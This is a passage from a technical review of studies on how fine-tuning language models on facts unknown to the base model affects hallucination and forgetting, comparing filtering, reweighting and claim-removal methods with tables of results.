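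For longer answers, the researchers trained a reward model to score responses without giving high scores to claims it couldn't judge. Reinforcement learning with it raised the share of true claims from 47% to 64% in biographies and from 45% to 80% in plot summaries. When asked about the show *Sam and Friends*, the model with ordinary tuning invented a furry yellow dog, while the model trained with the reward model described only a series of short films with puppets. This shows that developers can change how a model handles gaps in its knowledge, but it doesn't measure how much harm unknown facts in the tuning data did.

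### Losing facts the model already knew

Kaplan and colleagues count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model answered the question correctly before tuning. Their main measure therefore excludes guesses about facts the model had not learned before tuning.

They rebuilt Gekhman and colleagues' short-question setup with 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts about four relations, such as the country a place is in. Accuracy on the known training facts measured how well the model had learned the task, and accuracy on the unknown ones measured how many new facts it had learned. Accuracy on held-out known facts about the same relations measured retention, and it fell by the 15 points mentioned earlier.

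Half of the training set consisted of known facts of the same kinds as the held-out ones. The model ended with 99% accuracy on the known facts it trained on but only 78% on the held-out facts. Rehearsing known facts may have reduced the damage, but even a one-to-one ratio of known to new facts did not prevent the model from losing similar facts. Less secure knowledge was damaged more, with accuracy on held-out maybe-known facts falling from about 64% to 43%.

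If the harm comes from storing new facts, making them harder to store should reduce it. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by freezing some of the weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B during training. Each layer has attention weights and feed-forward weights, and earlier research links the feed-forward weights to stored facts. The table shows percent accuracy.

| Weights trained | New facts | Known training facts | Held-out facts |
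|---|---|---|---|
| All, with no unknown facts in the data | – | 99.9 | 95.8 |
| Attention | 1.0 | 94.6 | 93.1 |
| Feed-forward, "down" part only | 8.6 | 95.6 | 91.8 |
| Feed-forward, "gate" and "up" parts only | 24.2 | 97.7 | 88.3 |
| All feed-forward | 94.1 | 99.7 | 78.2 |
| All | 94.6 | 99.0 | 78.0 |

In every row but the first, the training data included the same unknown facts. Models that learned more of them generally lost more old ones, so exposure to unknown answers was not enough to cause the full loss. The relationship isn't perfectly regular, since two models with only one kind of attention weight trained learned under 1% of the new facts but still scored only 90.1% on held-out facts. Freezing is also an unreliable remedy. In the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, training the whole attention block did not prevent forgetting, so Kaplan and colleagues had to restrict training to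 a single kind of attention weight.

Developers who want the model to learn the new facts need another method. Self-distillation, which penalizes changes in the model's predictions, left held-out accuracy at 90.8% while the model learned 93.4% of the new facts. With LoRA and three methods that restrain the weights, the model learned a similar share of the new facts, but held-out accuracy was only 80% to 83%. This suggests that the size of the weight change matters less than which predictions it alters.

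### Similar names and random identifiers

To isolate the cause, Kaplan and colleagues invented between 1,000 and 1 million places and assigned each to a real country. Some names combined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the new facts with both kinds of name.

Accuracy on held-out facts fell by 39 points with a million name-like places, but by about 4 with a million random identifiers. The model stored the same number of new facts each time, so a simple shortage of storage can't explain the difference.

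The researchers also replaced one or two pieces of the name-like words with pieces of identifiers and trained on 10,000 facts of each kind. The similarity scores below compare the base model's internal representations of the invented names with those of real cities. A score of 1 would mean that the representations pointed in the same direction.

| Invented name | Similarity to real cities before tuning | Fall in held-out accuracy |
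|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of memory. Suppose the network stores each fact as a link between k, its representation of the subject, and u, the output direction for the answer. Training on new place j then changes the score of answer y for an old place h by approximately

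η ⟨u_y, u_{a_j} − ū_j⟩ × ⟨k_j, k_h⟩

Here η is the learning rate, a_j is the new place's country, and ū_j is the average output direction under the model's current predictions. The last factor is the overlap between the model's representations of the two places. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece pushes the answer for Milan towards Greece, because the model represents the two names similarly. An identifier overlaps less with Milan, so learning that it is in Greece does less damage to the answer for Milan.

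The typical disturbance from many new facts grows with √(M × mean squared overlap), where M is the number of new facts. The derivation assumes that every new fact has a different answer, but the experiments reused countries as answers. Kaplan and colleagues therefore use the formula to predict which conditions cause more forgetting, not how much they cause.

They consider the identifier result hard to reconcile with a purely behavioural explanation, because both kinds of name gave the model the same practice in producing unknown answers. The result counts against a habit of guessing that spreads to every question, but doesn't rule out a narrower one. A model can easily tell "Loc_fcfb46ee" from "Milan", so it might learn to treat identifiers one way and cities another. Dang and colleagues found that harm spreads mostly between similarly worded questions, which would fit either a narrow guessing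 habit or damage to old knowledge.

Changes inside the model support the interference explanation. Representations of the held-out places moved by about 11% when the model learned name-like places, but by only about 5% when it learned identifiers or used self-distillation. Applying the penalty to just the 76 likeliest tokens at each position cut the loss from about 10 points to 3, while using 76 random tokens didn't help. These results suggest that the damage occurs where plausible answers compete, such as Greece and Italy for Milan.

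### Teaching the facts before the task

Another way to test the explanations is to teach the model the unknown facts before instruction tuning. Liu, Chang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*, using a method called Prereq-Tune. They first trained a LoRA adapter on Llama-3-8B to store the facts that the tuning answers would need. They then froze it and trained a second adapter on the task. Finally, they removed the first adapter and tested the base model with only the second.

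For biographies, the training data covered 397 invented people, with five versions of the facts about each. The target biography in each version included only the facts in the matching knowledge adapter. This taught the task adapter to write only the facts the model had stored. The researchers then tested the models on real people and ran a similar experiment with medical subjects.

| Training | True claims in biographies | Claims per biography | True claims in medical answers |
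|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tuning on real subjects | 32.7% | 20.8 | 69.9% |
| Ordinary tuning on invented subjects | 15.4% | 20.6 | 64.4% |
| Prereq-Tune on the same invented subjects | 45.3% | 16.0 | 74.4% |

The model made roughly 3 true and 17 false claims per biography after ordinary tuning on invented people, and roughly 7 true and 9 false claims with Prereq-Tune. Shorter answers account for some of the gain in the percentage of true claims, but Prereq-Tune also did best in a comparison of models across a range of answer lengths.

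Another test supports the idea that the task adapter had learned to recall. Liu and colleagues made two knowledge adapters with conflicting facts about new invented people. For example, Mira Telka was an astrophysicist in one and an architect in the other. The model gave the answer that matched the knowledge adapter in use about 95% of the time, although the task adapter had never trained with these people or these knowledge adapters.

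The main comparison still doesn't separate guessing from interference, because Prereq-Tune should prevent both. It gives the model answers to recall during task training, so the model shouldn't learn to guess. It also keeps the new facts in an adapter that is later discarded, so they shouldn't damage old knowledge. Without that adapter, the model answered only 4% of questions about the invented training facts, compared with 58% after ordinary tuning on them.

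A less prominent experiment distinguishes better between the two explanations. The researchers trained a single adapter on the plain facts and the questions together, so the model could learn the answers but had to store them in the weights used for testing. It answered 40.7% of short questions about real subjects correctly, compared with 46.4% after ordinary tuning on real questions and 47.9% after Prereq-Tune. If guessing were the whole problem, supplying the facts should have helped. Interference explains the lower accuracy more easily, and Liu and colleagues also suggest forgetting as the cause. But the model trained on many of the questions before it had learned their answers, so it could also have learned to guess.

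### How both explanations can hold

The two explanations mostly account for errors on different questions. A tuned model could guess a birthplace it never knew because its training rewarded an answer, and it could also get Milan's country wrong, which it had known, because training on a similar name disturbed the stored fact. Kang and colleagues' results are good evidence for the first kind of error, and Kaplan and colleagues' results are good evidence for the second.

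Some remedies address both guessing and damage to old knowledge, so their success can't show which explanation is right. Gekhman and colleagues replaced answers the model didn't know with "I don't know." This taught the model to decline, but it also removed the new facts that could have interfered with old ones.

Wrong answers after tuning can also have other causes. When Shi and colleagues tuned models on new facts, the grader couldn't extract an answer from 45% of responses to a set of reasoning problems, up from 6%. Many of these failures came from a change in format. Kaplan and colleagues also acknowledge that some "forgotten" facts may still be in the weights but have become harder to recall.

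### Predictions for a large mixture

Kang and colleagues' blind guess depends only on the unknown examples and their targets, while Kaplan and colleagues' disturbance depends on how many new facts the model learns and how much they overlap with old ones. Neither formula includes the overall share of unknown facts. For the invented mixture with 2,000 unknown medical examples, the formulas give the predictions below. These predictions are inferences from small experiments and assume that the model handles medical questions separately from other tasks and that the number of passes over the unknown facts stays the same.

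| Change to the mixture | Guessing about unknown medical facts | Errors on known medical facts |
|---|---|---|
| Add 100,000 code and translation examples | Little change | Little change |
| Add known medical facts | Little change, unless they help the model tell what it knows | Fewer errors on the added facts, less certain for others |
| Add 2,000 different unknown medical questions with "I don't know" as the target | About half as much | Little change |
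| Penalise changes in the model's predictions | Uncertain | Far fewer errors |

The third row follows from the blind guess because half of the unknown medical examples would now have a refusal as their target. The model might also start refusing questions it could answer, as happened in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment.

Both explanations therefore give reasons to doubt that unrelated tasks reduce the harm, but they could be wrong about large mixtures. For example, varied tasks might change how the model represents medical names, or make it less able to fit the unknown facts within a fixed training budget.

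Kaplan and colleagues ran one test closer to ordinary instruction tuning, training Qwen2.5-1.5B on 15,000 Alpaca examples for five epochs. They measured retention on 229 questions about facts the base model knew well. The model answered about 188 correctly before tuning and 199 after three epochs, but only 184 after four and 182 after five. It finished at about 195 with self-distillation, and at about 197 when they trained only the attention weights.

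The late fall resembles the one in the controlled experiments, so a varied mixture did not obviously prevent it. But the test is small, and the final score was only about six questions below the starting one. The researchers also didn't train a model on Alpaca without its unknown facts, so they can't attribute the fall to those facts.

Early stopping can come too late to prevent a model from losing old knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues chose the fourth epoch as the stopping point because the model's general responses scored best there, but by then it could no longer answer about 15 of the factual questions it could answer an epoch earlier.

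## Removing whole examples from general instruction sets

Filtering experiments come close to providing the comparison missing from Kaplan and colleagues' Alpaca test. Researchers test every example in a general instruction set against the base model, remove those that seem to depend on knowledge it lacks, and compare a model tuned on the rest with one tuned on the full set. In *Knowledge Verification to Nip Hallucination in the Bud*, Wan, Huang and colleagues (2024) did this with WizardLM-Evol-Instruct-70k, a mixture of 70,000 examples derived from Alpaca. They call their method Knowledge Consistent Alignment.

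### A three-question exam for each example

GPT-3.5 did most of the sorting, and the base model only had to sit an exam:

1. GPT-3.5 decided whether each instruction called for factual information. Its worked examples included a request to compare two phones, which does, and a request for a poem about water in the Tang style, which doesn't.
2. For each instruction that did, GPT-3.5 wrote a passage of background knowledge.
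3. From the passage, it wrote three multiple-choice questions with four options each.
4. The base model answered by assigning probabilities to the options, and the researchers took the likeliest one as its answer. If its accuracy was below 0.67, they classed the example as inconsistent with the model's knowledge.

Two right answers out of three is 0.667, so the base model had to get all three right. This rule is strict, since a model with a 90% chance of answering each question correctly would fail 27% of its exams if the questions were independent.

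The exam also differs from Gekhman and colleagues' test because the base model only has to recognise an answer, which is easier than producing it, and because the questions cover the background to an instruction instead of the claims in the target response. A model could pass an exam on photosynthesis but lack a date that the response mentions, or fail on background that the response never uses. The Tang poem gets no exam, although it depends on stored knowledge in the same way as Becker and colleagues' haiku.

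By this test, about 30% of the mixture (roughly 21,000 examples) was inconsistent with the knowledge of Pythia 7B, an open base model with a comparatively small pre-training corpus. The share was much smaller for Llama-2 7B and smaller still for Mistral 7B. It was also smaller for Llama-2 13B than for Llama-2 7B, though both had the same pre-training corpus.

Wan and colleagues tried discarding the inconsistent examples, adding the reference passage to the instruction (which they call open-book tuning), and replacing the response with "I don't know the factual information required to answer this instruction". They then tuned each model for three epochs.

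### A difference of three prompts

GPT-4 scored the tuned models' responses, usually giving a 1 if a response conflicted with a reference passage or known facts and a 0 if it did not. A response with one false claim therefore scored the same as a response with ten. When asked about the longest English word, Llama-2 7B answered "antidisestablishmentarianism" after standard tuning. GPT-4 marked this as a hallucination because the passage gave a longer word, the name of a lung disease. After tuning with some examples removed, the model correctly gave the longer word.

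The table shows the hallucination rates for Llama-2 7B. The number of scored prompts is inferred from the published percentages, which fit totals slightly smaller than the listed test set sizes. On VicunaEval, for example, the four models' refusal rates correspond to 33, 10, 4 and 12 prompts out of 78.

| Test | Scored prompts | Standard tuning | Discarding | Fewer hallucinated responses after discarding | Open-book tuning |
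|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMAEval | 295 | 32.03% | 30.95% | about 3.5 | 31.69% |
| VicunaEval | 78 | 24.36% | 20.51% | 3 | 21.15% |
| WizardLMEval | 202 | 49.50% | 46.53% | 6 | 45.54% |
| TruthfulQA | 94 | 63.83% | 54.26% | 9 | 59.04% |

(The half prompt suggests that GPT-4 sometimes gave a score between 0 and 1.)

None of these differences is convincing by itself. The largest, 9.6 points on TruthfulQA, has a margin of error of about 14 points in an unpaired comparison. Over all four tests, the rate fell from about 41% to 38%, with a margin of error of about 5 points. A paired analysis would be more precise, but it requires knowing how many responses got better and how many got worse.

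The consistency of the results is better evidence. Discarding lowered the hallucination rate in all 16 comparisons, across four base models and four tests. The comparisons are not independent, because each model's four results come from the same two training runs, but 16 out of 16 would still be surprising if discarding did nothing. Models with more examples discarded also tended to improve more. The average fall was 3.7 points for Pythia and 4.4 for Llama-2 7B, which had more discarded, against 1.9 for Mistral and 1.6 for Llama-2 13B.

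That pattern would be expected if unknown facts caused the harm, but also if the models benefited from training on less data. With three epochs and batches of 128, training on the full mixture takes about 1,640 updates, and discarding 30% of it cuts this to about 1,150. Discarding the same number of examples at random would have separated the two explanations, but Wan and colleagues report no such run.

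Open-book tuning partly substitutes for that control because it keeps every example, and therefore the same number of updates. It lowered hallucination in Llama-2 and Mistral by an average of 2.0 to 3.1 points, about as much as discarding did, so a shorter training run is less likely to explain the whole benefit of discarding. The result also fits Ren and colleagues' finding that a model does better after tuning when the prompt supplies the knowledge it needs. But open-book tuning raised Pythia's hallucination rate on three of the four tests, including by 7.6 points on LIMAEval. Wan and colleagues suggest that Pythia's training data contained so many passages that the model struggled to follow instructions without one.

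Discarding inconsistent examples also changes the mix of tasks in the data. GPT-3.5 judged that every inconsistent example needed factual information, so the remaining mixture has a larger share of rewriting, fiction and similar tasks. If the discarded responses were longer or more detailed than average, the model would also learn to write less, and Ghosh and colleagues found that shorter training responses reduced hallucination. Wan and colleagues do not compare the lengths, but they did ask GPT-4 to rate responses for helpfulness, including the level of detail. The Llama-2 7B model's scores hardly changed after discarding (from 8.16 to 8.24 on LIMAEval and from 6.93 to 6.92 on TruthfulQA). A large drop in detail would probably have lowered them.

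### Comparing one base model with another

Wan and colleagues also plot hallucination rate against the share of inconsistent examples for the three 7-billion-parameter models and describe a direct correlation. Pythia has the most inconsistent examples and the highest hallucination rate by a wide margin.

This correlation is very weak evidence about how unknown facts in the tuning data affect hallucination. All three models trained on the same mixture, so the share of inconsistent examples differs only because the base models differ. A weak base model knows less, so it fails more exams and makes more false claims, whatever data its developers tune it on. The correlation would appear even if unknown facts in tuning were harmless. Three models are also too few to establish a trend, and the two stronger ones do not always follow it. Mistral had fewer inconsistent examples than Llama-2 7B, yet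 it hallucinated more on LIMAEval after standard tuning (35.9% against 32.0%).

### Refusals and the prompts that drop out

Training on refusals produced the lowest hallucination rate in 10 of the 16 comparisons. For Llama-2 7B on TruthfulQA, the rate fell from 63.8% to 49.2%. But Wan and colleagues left refused prompts out of the calculation, and the model refused 36% of the questions on that test. They also found that the model with standard tuning hallucinated much more often than usual on the refused prompts, so some of the fall comes from scoring the refusal-trained model on easier questions.

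Pythia is the extreme case. It refused 89 of the 94 scored TruthfulQA questions, so its reported hallucination rate of 60% is based on only five answers, three of which were counted as hallucinations.

Over the four tests, the Llama-2 7B model refused 105 prompts. With refusals counted separately, it gave about 68 fewer responses with hallucinations than the model with standard tuning, and about 37 fewer without any. So the refusals mostly replaced bad answers, but the model also lost roughly one good answer for every two bad ones it avoided.

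GPT-4's helpfulness rating of the Llama-2 7B model dropped accordingly, from 8.16 to 7.67 on LIMAEval, from 7.43 to 6.09 on WizardLMEval, and from 6.93 to 4.95 on TruthfulQA. Relabelling 30% of the mixture led Pythia to refuse more than half of the LIMAEval prompts, and its rating there dropped from 6.07 to 3.51.

### Selecting the most familiar 5%

Later researchers went further and kept only a small part of the data. In *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) introduce NOVA, a method that ranks every example by its quality and by how familiar it is to the base model. They train on the top 5, 10 or 15% of Alpaca and of Alpaca-GPT4, whose responses GPT-4 wrote.

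To measure familiarity, they sample ten responses to each instruction from the base model. Each response has an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, which they take from the model's last layer. They then measure the spread of the ten embeddings by their differential entropy

DE = ½ log((2πe)^d det Σ)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings and d is the number of dimensions. A low value means that the model gave much the same answer each time. (Ten vectors cannot span thousands of dimensions, so the determinant is zero unless the calculation includes some correction, which the formula leaves out.)

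The other half of the test compares the target response with the ten sampled responses. A smaller language model groups the samples by meaning, placing two together if each implies the other, and then finds the group that best matches the target. The familiarity score is that group's share of the samples divided by the entropy.

Familiarity scoring works well for short factual answers but poorly for open-ended requests. In Alpaca, the example with the highest score is a request for the opposite of "assured", answered with "Doubtful", and the example with the lowest is a request for five songs for a summer night's party. Ten playlists from the same model will differ even if every song is familiar to it, so a low score can result from a request having many good answers rather than from unknown facts in its answer. Filtering by this score therefore also selects for short, closed tasks.

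Si and colleagues added the quality ranking to counter this. They compared NOVA with three earlier selection methods that ignore familiarity. IFD selects examples by how difficult their instructions are to follow, CaR by quality and diversity, and Nuggets by how much they help a model with other tasks when included in the prompt. The table shows FActScore, the percentage of claims that are supported, and the average number of claims per biography for 500 biographies written by Llama-3-8B.

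| Training data | Alpaca: FActScore | Alpaca: claims | Alpaca-GPT4: FActScore | Alpaca-GPT4: claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 42.4 | 17.1 | 41.9 | 32.0 |
| 5% chosen by IFD | 48.1 | 21.0 | 46.7 | 39.2 |
| 5% chosen by CaR | 47.9 | 16.2 | 46.9 | 41.1 |
| 5% chosen by Nuggets | 48.2 | 18.3 | 47.2 | 42.3 |
| 5% chosen by NOVA | 50.3 | 17.9 | 50.5 | 33.8 |

Training on NOVA's 5% selection beats training on the full dataset by about 8 points, but the other three methods get well over half of that gain without testing what the model knows. Si and colleagues did not include a random 5% subset, which would have shown whether hallucination falls because the examples are better or because the dataset is smaller. Size may well matter, since three epochs on 5% of Alpaca take about 490 updates instead of 9,750, and Gekhman and colleagues found that harm grows as a model fits more unknown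 facts. NOVA's advantage over the full dataset also shrinks as it keeps more data, from 7.9 points at 5% to 3.5 at 15%.

The gap between NOVA and the other methods is a fairer estimate of what familiarity contributes, because the subsets are equal in size. NOVA beats the best of the three by 2 points on Alpaca and 3 on Alpaca-GPT4. On Alpaca-GPT4, part of the gap could come from length, since NOVA's biographies contain fewer claims and a shorter biography can be limited to safer facts. On Alpaca, however, the model trained on CaR's selection made fewer claims than the one trained on NOVA's and still scored lower.

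Some other results are more favourable to the familiarity test. With the original LLaMA at the 5% setting, NOVA gained 5.0 points, while the three quality methods gained at most 1.6. LongFact asks for long descriptions of objects and concepts. On this benchmark, NOVA at 5% of Alpaca raised Llama-3-8B's share of supported claims from 83.1% to 87.6%, while none of the quality methods got above 84.9%.

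Si and colleagues also trained models on equal-sized subsets of Alpaca-GPT4 chosen by either the familiarity ranking or the quality ranking alone, and tested instruction following on MT-Bench, a set of 80 varied questions.

| Training data | FActScore | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 41.9 | 64.3 |
| 5% by quality only | 43.7 | 65.2 |
| 5% by familiarity only | 55.6 | 48.6 |
| 5% by both | 50.5 | 64.6 |

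The 12-point difference between the middle rows is weaker evidence for the familiarity test than it looks, because the comparison controls for the number of examples but not for their quality or length. A model trained mostly on answers like "Doubtful" would probably write very short biographies with only the best-known facts, and its poor MT-Bench score suggests it had become a worse assistant in general. Si and colleagues report the number of claims per biography for their main experiments but not for this one, so the effect of length is unknown.

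### Giving unknown facts less weight

Filtering changes the size of the dataset. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026), by researchers at the Korean company Naver Cloud and two universities, avoids this by keeping every example and changing how much each one counts. Its data consists of question-answering sets on general knowledge (HaluEval), medicine (MedQA) and science (SciQ), rather than a general mixture.

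The researchers asked Llama 3.2-3B each training question five times, with different worked examples in the prompt. If s is the fraction of correct answers, the example's weight in training is

w = (5s + 1) / 6

A fact the model always gets right has a weight of 1, and a fact it never gets right has a weight of 1/6. For facts the model never gets right, the researchers also added a special token meaning "I don't know" after the target answer, so the model still learns to give an answer but can mark it as doubtful.

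The share of unknown examples depended on how the researchers checked the answers. In MedQA it was 88% when they required an exact match and 67% when a language model judged the meaning. In SciQ it was 40% with exact matching and 14% with the language model. The language model's judgments agreed best with a human annotator's, so exact matching may overstate how much of a dataset is unknown.

The table shows percent accuracy on test questions from the same three sets.

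| Training | HaluEval | MedQA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 31.0 | 20.4 | 62.7 |
| Known examples only | 29.5 | 17.2 | 63.9 |
| Weighted, without the "I don't know" token | 30.5 | 21.1 | 65.9 |
| Weighted, with the token | 29.8 | 18.5 | 62.6 |

Removing unknown examples made two of the three results worse. The drop was largest on MedQA, which also had the most unknown examples, so the model may have had too little left to train on. Weighting without the token raised average accuracy by 1.2 points, and by 1.4 points with Qwen2.5-3B. This comparison keeps the examples, their quality and their length constant, unlike the other two filtering methods. The benefit is small, and Llama did slightly worse on HaluEval.

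The token was more useful than the accuracy figures suggest. On HaluEval, 92% of the answers the model marked as doubtful were wrong, compared with about 70% if it had marked answers at random. On SciQ the figures were 78% and 37%. On MedQA they were 91% and about 82%, a much smaller improvement, because the model got most of the questions wrong anyway. The weights mattered here too, since the model marked 22% of its correct HaluEval answers as doubtful when all examples had equal weight, but only 11% when known facts counted for more.

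### What developers add to their mixtures

Some developers also tailor tuning data to what a model knows, but by adding examples rather than removing them. According to the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), Microsoft's model would almost never admit ignorance without such data. Asked for the 297th highest ranked tennis player, it would invent a plausible name. Its developers put as much information as they could into pre-training and relied on later training to teach the model the limits of its knowledge.

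They paired each question with the correct answer if the base model usually got it right, and with a refusal if it usually got it wrong. Questions with a false premise or an invented subject also got refusals. They then trained on preferences between pairs of responses, ranking a correct answer above a refusal and a refusal above a wrong answer. They expected this to reduce the number of correct answers, because a model that guesses is sometimes lucky. In their illustration, a model that had answered 6% of hard questions correctly might end up answering 3% correctly and 3% incorrectly, and refusing the other 94%.

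Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) is much briefer. Google DeepMind included tuning data that encourages the model to attribute claims to the text in its prompt, to hedge, and to refuse. The report says this improved factuality metrics without making the model worse on other metrics, but it gives no figures and does not assess the three kinds of data separately. Its list of what was filtered out of the tuning data includes certain personal information, unsafe or toxic outputs, responses in which the model misidentifies itself, and duplicates, but not facts unknown to the base model.

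Neither company isolates the effect of unknown facts. Refusal and hedging data could reduce hallucination even in a mixture with no unknown facts, since a base model already tends to guess. This data also does not remove any unknown facts elsewhere in the mixture.

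## Removing unknown claims from human-written answers

When researchers discard a whole example, they also lose the facts in it that the base model had already learned. A long answer about the American Revolution might contain thirty claims, only three of them obscure, and a filter that works on whole examples has to keep or drop all thirty. Some researchers have therefore changed the answers instead of discarding them.

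### Replacing human answers with the model's own

In an early experiment of this kind, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, tuned Llama-2 7B on biographies of 495 people that the base model itself had written. The base model wrote one training set from memory and the other with retrieved Wikipedia passages in its prompt. The passages made it much more accurate, raising its FActScore on test biographies from 39.1% to 55.4%. But the model tuned on the more accurate set scored 35.7%, slightly lower than the 37.9% of the model tuned on the set written from memory.

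That gap is small for a test of 183 people. It was much larger when the researchers then trained the models on pairs of biographies, one marked as better. A model trained to prefer the biographies written with passages scored 23.5% and made about 35 false claims per biography. A model trained to prefer the more accurate of its own biographies scored 41.6%.

Lin and colleagues then moved to a larger base model, Llama-2 70B, and a general mixture of 3,200 Open Assistant instructions with human-written responses. They used a language model to identify the 1,013 instructions that needed factual knowledge. For these, they replaced the human response with responses sampled from the base model. They left the other 2,187 examples unchanged.

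The FActScore for biographies rose from 44.7% to 49.5%. The average biography had 19.5 false claims instead of 26.8, and 19.9 true ones instead of 21.1. The score also rose from 38.6% to 41.4% on factual questions from an Alpaca test set, but hardly changed on a third set (54.4% and 54.2%). The model followed general instructions about as well as before.

About two-thirds of the instructions did not call for facts, and these had the same responses in both runs. Replacing the human responses to the remaining third with the base model's still led to an improvement, which suggests that ordinary instructions do not reliably offset the harm from unknown facts. But the base model's responses also differ from human ones in style and length, so unknown facts may not explain the whole improvement. The replacement responses can also contain the base model's own errors.

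### Scoring each claim

In *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) kept the human answers and removed only the claims for which the base model's estimated uncertainty was high. They used GPT-4o to split each answer into atomic claims, then scored each claim based on claim-conditioned probability (CCP).

To calculate it, they feed the answer to the base model and look at which tokens it considers likely at each position in the claim. A second model then decides whether each alternative would agree with what the human wrote, contradict it, or do neither. For a token x,

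CCP(x) = P(alternatives that agree) / P(alternatives that agree or contradict)

and for a whole claim,

uncertainty = 1 − Π CCP(x)

where the product covers every token in the claim.

Suppose the claim is "She worked as a doctor". At the last word, the base model assigns 30% probability to "doctor", 20% to "physician", 25% to "lawyer", and 25% to words such as "volunteer" that neither agree with "doctor" nor contradict it. The CCP is 50/75, or about 0.67. If the CCP of every other word is 1, the claim's uncertainty is 0.33. The split between "doctor" and "physician" doesn't add to the uncertainty, because it concerns only the wording.

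The score takes little compute, but it can make a predictable claim look like a known one. If the previous sentence of the answer said that the woman ran a clinic, a model can easily predict "doctor" even if its training data never mentioned her. Becker and colleagues, who later retested this method and FLAME, also criticise CCP for depending on a claim's phrasing and position.

Wu and colleagues ranked all the claims in a dataset by uncertainty and removed those above the 75th percentile. This labels a quarter of the claims "unknown" whatever the base model knows. The cut-off would remove that quarter even if the model knew nearly everything in the data, and would keep many claims the model could not have produced if it knew very little. The researchers acknowledge that the cut-off might not suit every test. Because the cut-off fixes the share removed, the 25% does not measure how much of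 the data was unknown and cannot be compared with the fifth that Becker and colleagues found in Open Assistant.

GPT-4o then combined the remaining claims into a new answer, with instructions to use all of them and add nothing. The researchers rewrote answers only for requests that GPT-4o had tagged as purely information-seeking. If GPT-4o had also tagged a request as advice or reasoning, they kept the original answer, including any unknown facts.

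### Truthfulness with more data

The main dataset, LFRQA, pairs questions with long human-written answers. Many of these answers contain niche knowledge that a model would normally need to look up. Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B for three epochs on between 10% and 100% of the dataset. They tested the models on 500 biographies and on descriptions of 500 entities from WildHalu, a benchmark that covers fields such as computing, finance and geography. They measured truthfulness as the percentage of claims judged true by a fact-checking system that could look up evidence.

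With the original answers, Llama's truthfulness on biographies fell from 56.54% after training on 10% of LFRQA to 50.15% after training on all of it. With the filtered answers, truthfulness rose as the amount of data increased.

Moving from 10% to 100% of LFRQA in this sweep gives the model about ten times as many uncertain claims and ten times as many updates, while the share of uncertain claims should stay near a quarter. The fall in truthfulness could therefore be an effect of longer training, but the filtered runs make that less likely, because they also became about ten times as long and truthfulness went up. For Llama, then, more of the same mixture did more harm, which is hard to explain if only the share of unknown claims matters.

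The trend may not hold for other base models. Wu and colleagues tested only this one and left larger models to future work.

The benefit may not come entirely from removing unknown claims. The filtered answers are also shorter than the human-written originals, and GPT-4o wrote them. A fairer comparison, which the filtered and unfiltered datasets don't include, would have GPT-4o rewrite the original answers after removing a random quarter of the claims.

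On the entity benchmark, Llama's truthfulness with the original answers fell from 82.22% to 73.77% as the amount of LFRQA increased. Filtering helped here too. Wu and colleagues report a p-value of 0.00001526 for the effect of filtering on Llama's truthfulness. This is 1 in 2¹⁶, the smallest value a one-sided version of their test can give for 16 pairs, so filtering apparently helped in all 16 comparisons (four amounts of LFRQA, with and without LIMA, on two benchmarks). The comparisons are not independent, because each model was tested on both benchmarks.

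Filtered training also made the answers less informative. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of a model tuned only on LIMA, judging qualities such as relevance, depth and detail but ignoring correctness. The p-value again implies that filtering lowered this helpfulness score in all 16 comparisons. A developer who removes obscure claims from the training answers should expect the model to say less and to leave out some true information.

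### Adding LIMA

Wu and colleagues also added LIMA to each amount of LFRQA, which comes close to testing dilution, something most studies don't do. GPT-4o classed only 171 of LIMA's thousand or so examples as purely information-seeking. The rest, such as stories and code, resemble the unrelated tasks a developer adds to build a general assistant.

The table shows the percentage of true claims for Llama, all with the original answers.

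| Share of LFRQA used | Biographies, without LIMA | Biographies, with LIMA | Entities, without LIMA | Entities, with LIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44.43 | – | 77.43 |
| 10% | 56.54 | 50.97 | 82.22 | 79.43 |
| 40% | 53.41 | 47.51 | 79.00 | 73.89 |
| 70% | 49.15 | 44.31 | 75.32 | 73.65 |
| 100% | 50.15 | 46.81 | 73.77 | 73.04 |

Adding LIMA lowered truthfulness in all eight comparisons. On both benchmarks, the drop was smallest when the model trained on all of LFRQA, where LIMA made up the smallest part of the mixture. This is good evidence that adding varied, carefully chosen instructions to a set full of niche facts doesn't automatically dilute the effect of those facts, and can result in a model that makes more false claims.

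It doesn't show that unrelated tasks fail to dilute the harm, though, because LIMA changes two other things. First, it adds unknown claims of its own. Wu and colleagues point to a LIMA answer that cites a 2009 paper on glial cell migration in the brain, which is probably too obscure for the base model to have learned. Second, LIMA trains a model to give long, detailed answers, and Ghosh and colleagues found that shortening those answers reduced hallucination.

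The first row of the table suggests that the second change matters a great deal. LIMA alone produced a biography score of 44.43%, and adding 10% of LFRQA raised it to 50.97%. LFRQA contains plenty of niche knowledge, so adding it should not have helped if unknown claims were the main influence on these scores. More likely, LFRQA pulled the model away from LIMA's expansive style. The helpfulness scores for biographies are consistent with this. The model trained on LIMA alone scores 50 by definition, the model trained on 10% of LFRQA alone scored 22.1, and the model trained on both scored 34.7.

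A cleaner test would add instructions whose answers contain no factual claims and resemble the existing answers in length and detail. Any change in truthfulness would then come from the extra tasks or the extra training.

Small differences in the table are also weak evidence. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues added notes about uncertainty to LIMA's 171 information-seeking answers. The resulting model scored 67.62% on the entity benchmark instead of 77.43%, even though they removed the notes from its answers before scoring. Either changing a sixth of the examples can change the score by about ten points, or scores vary a lot between runs.

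### Keeping the claims and marking the doubts

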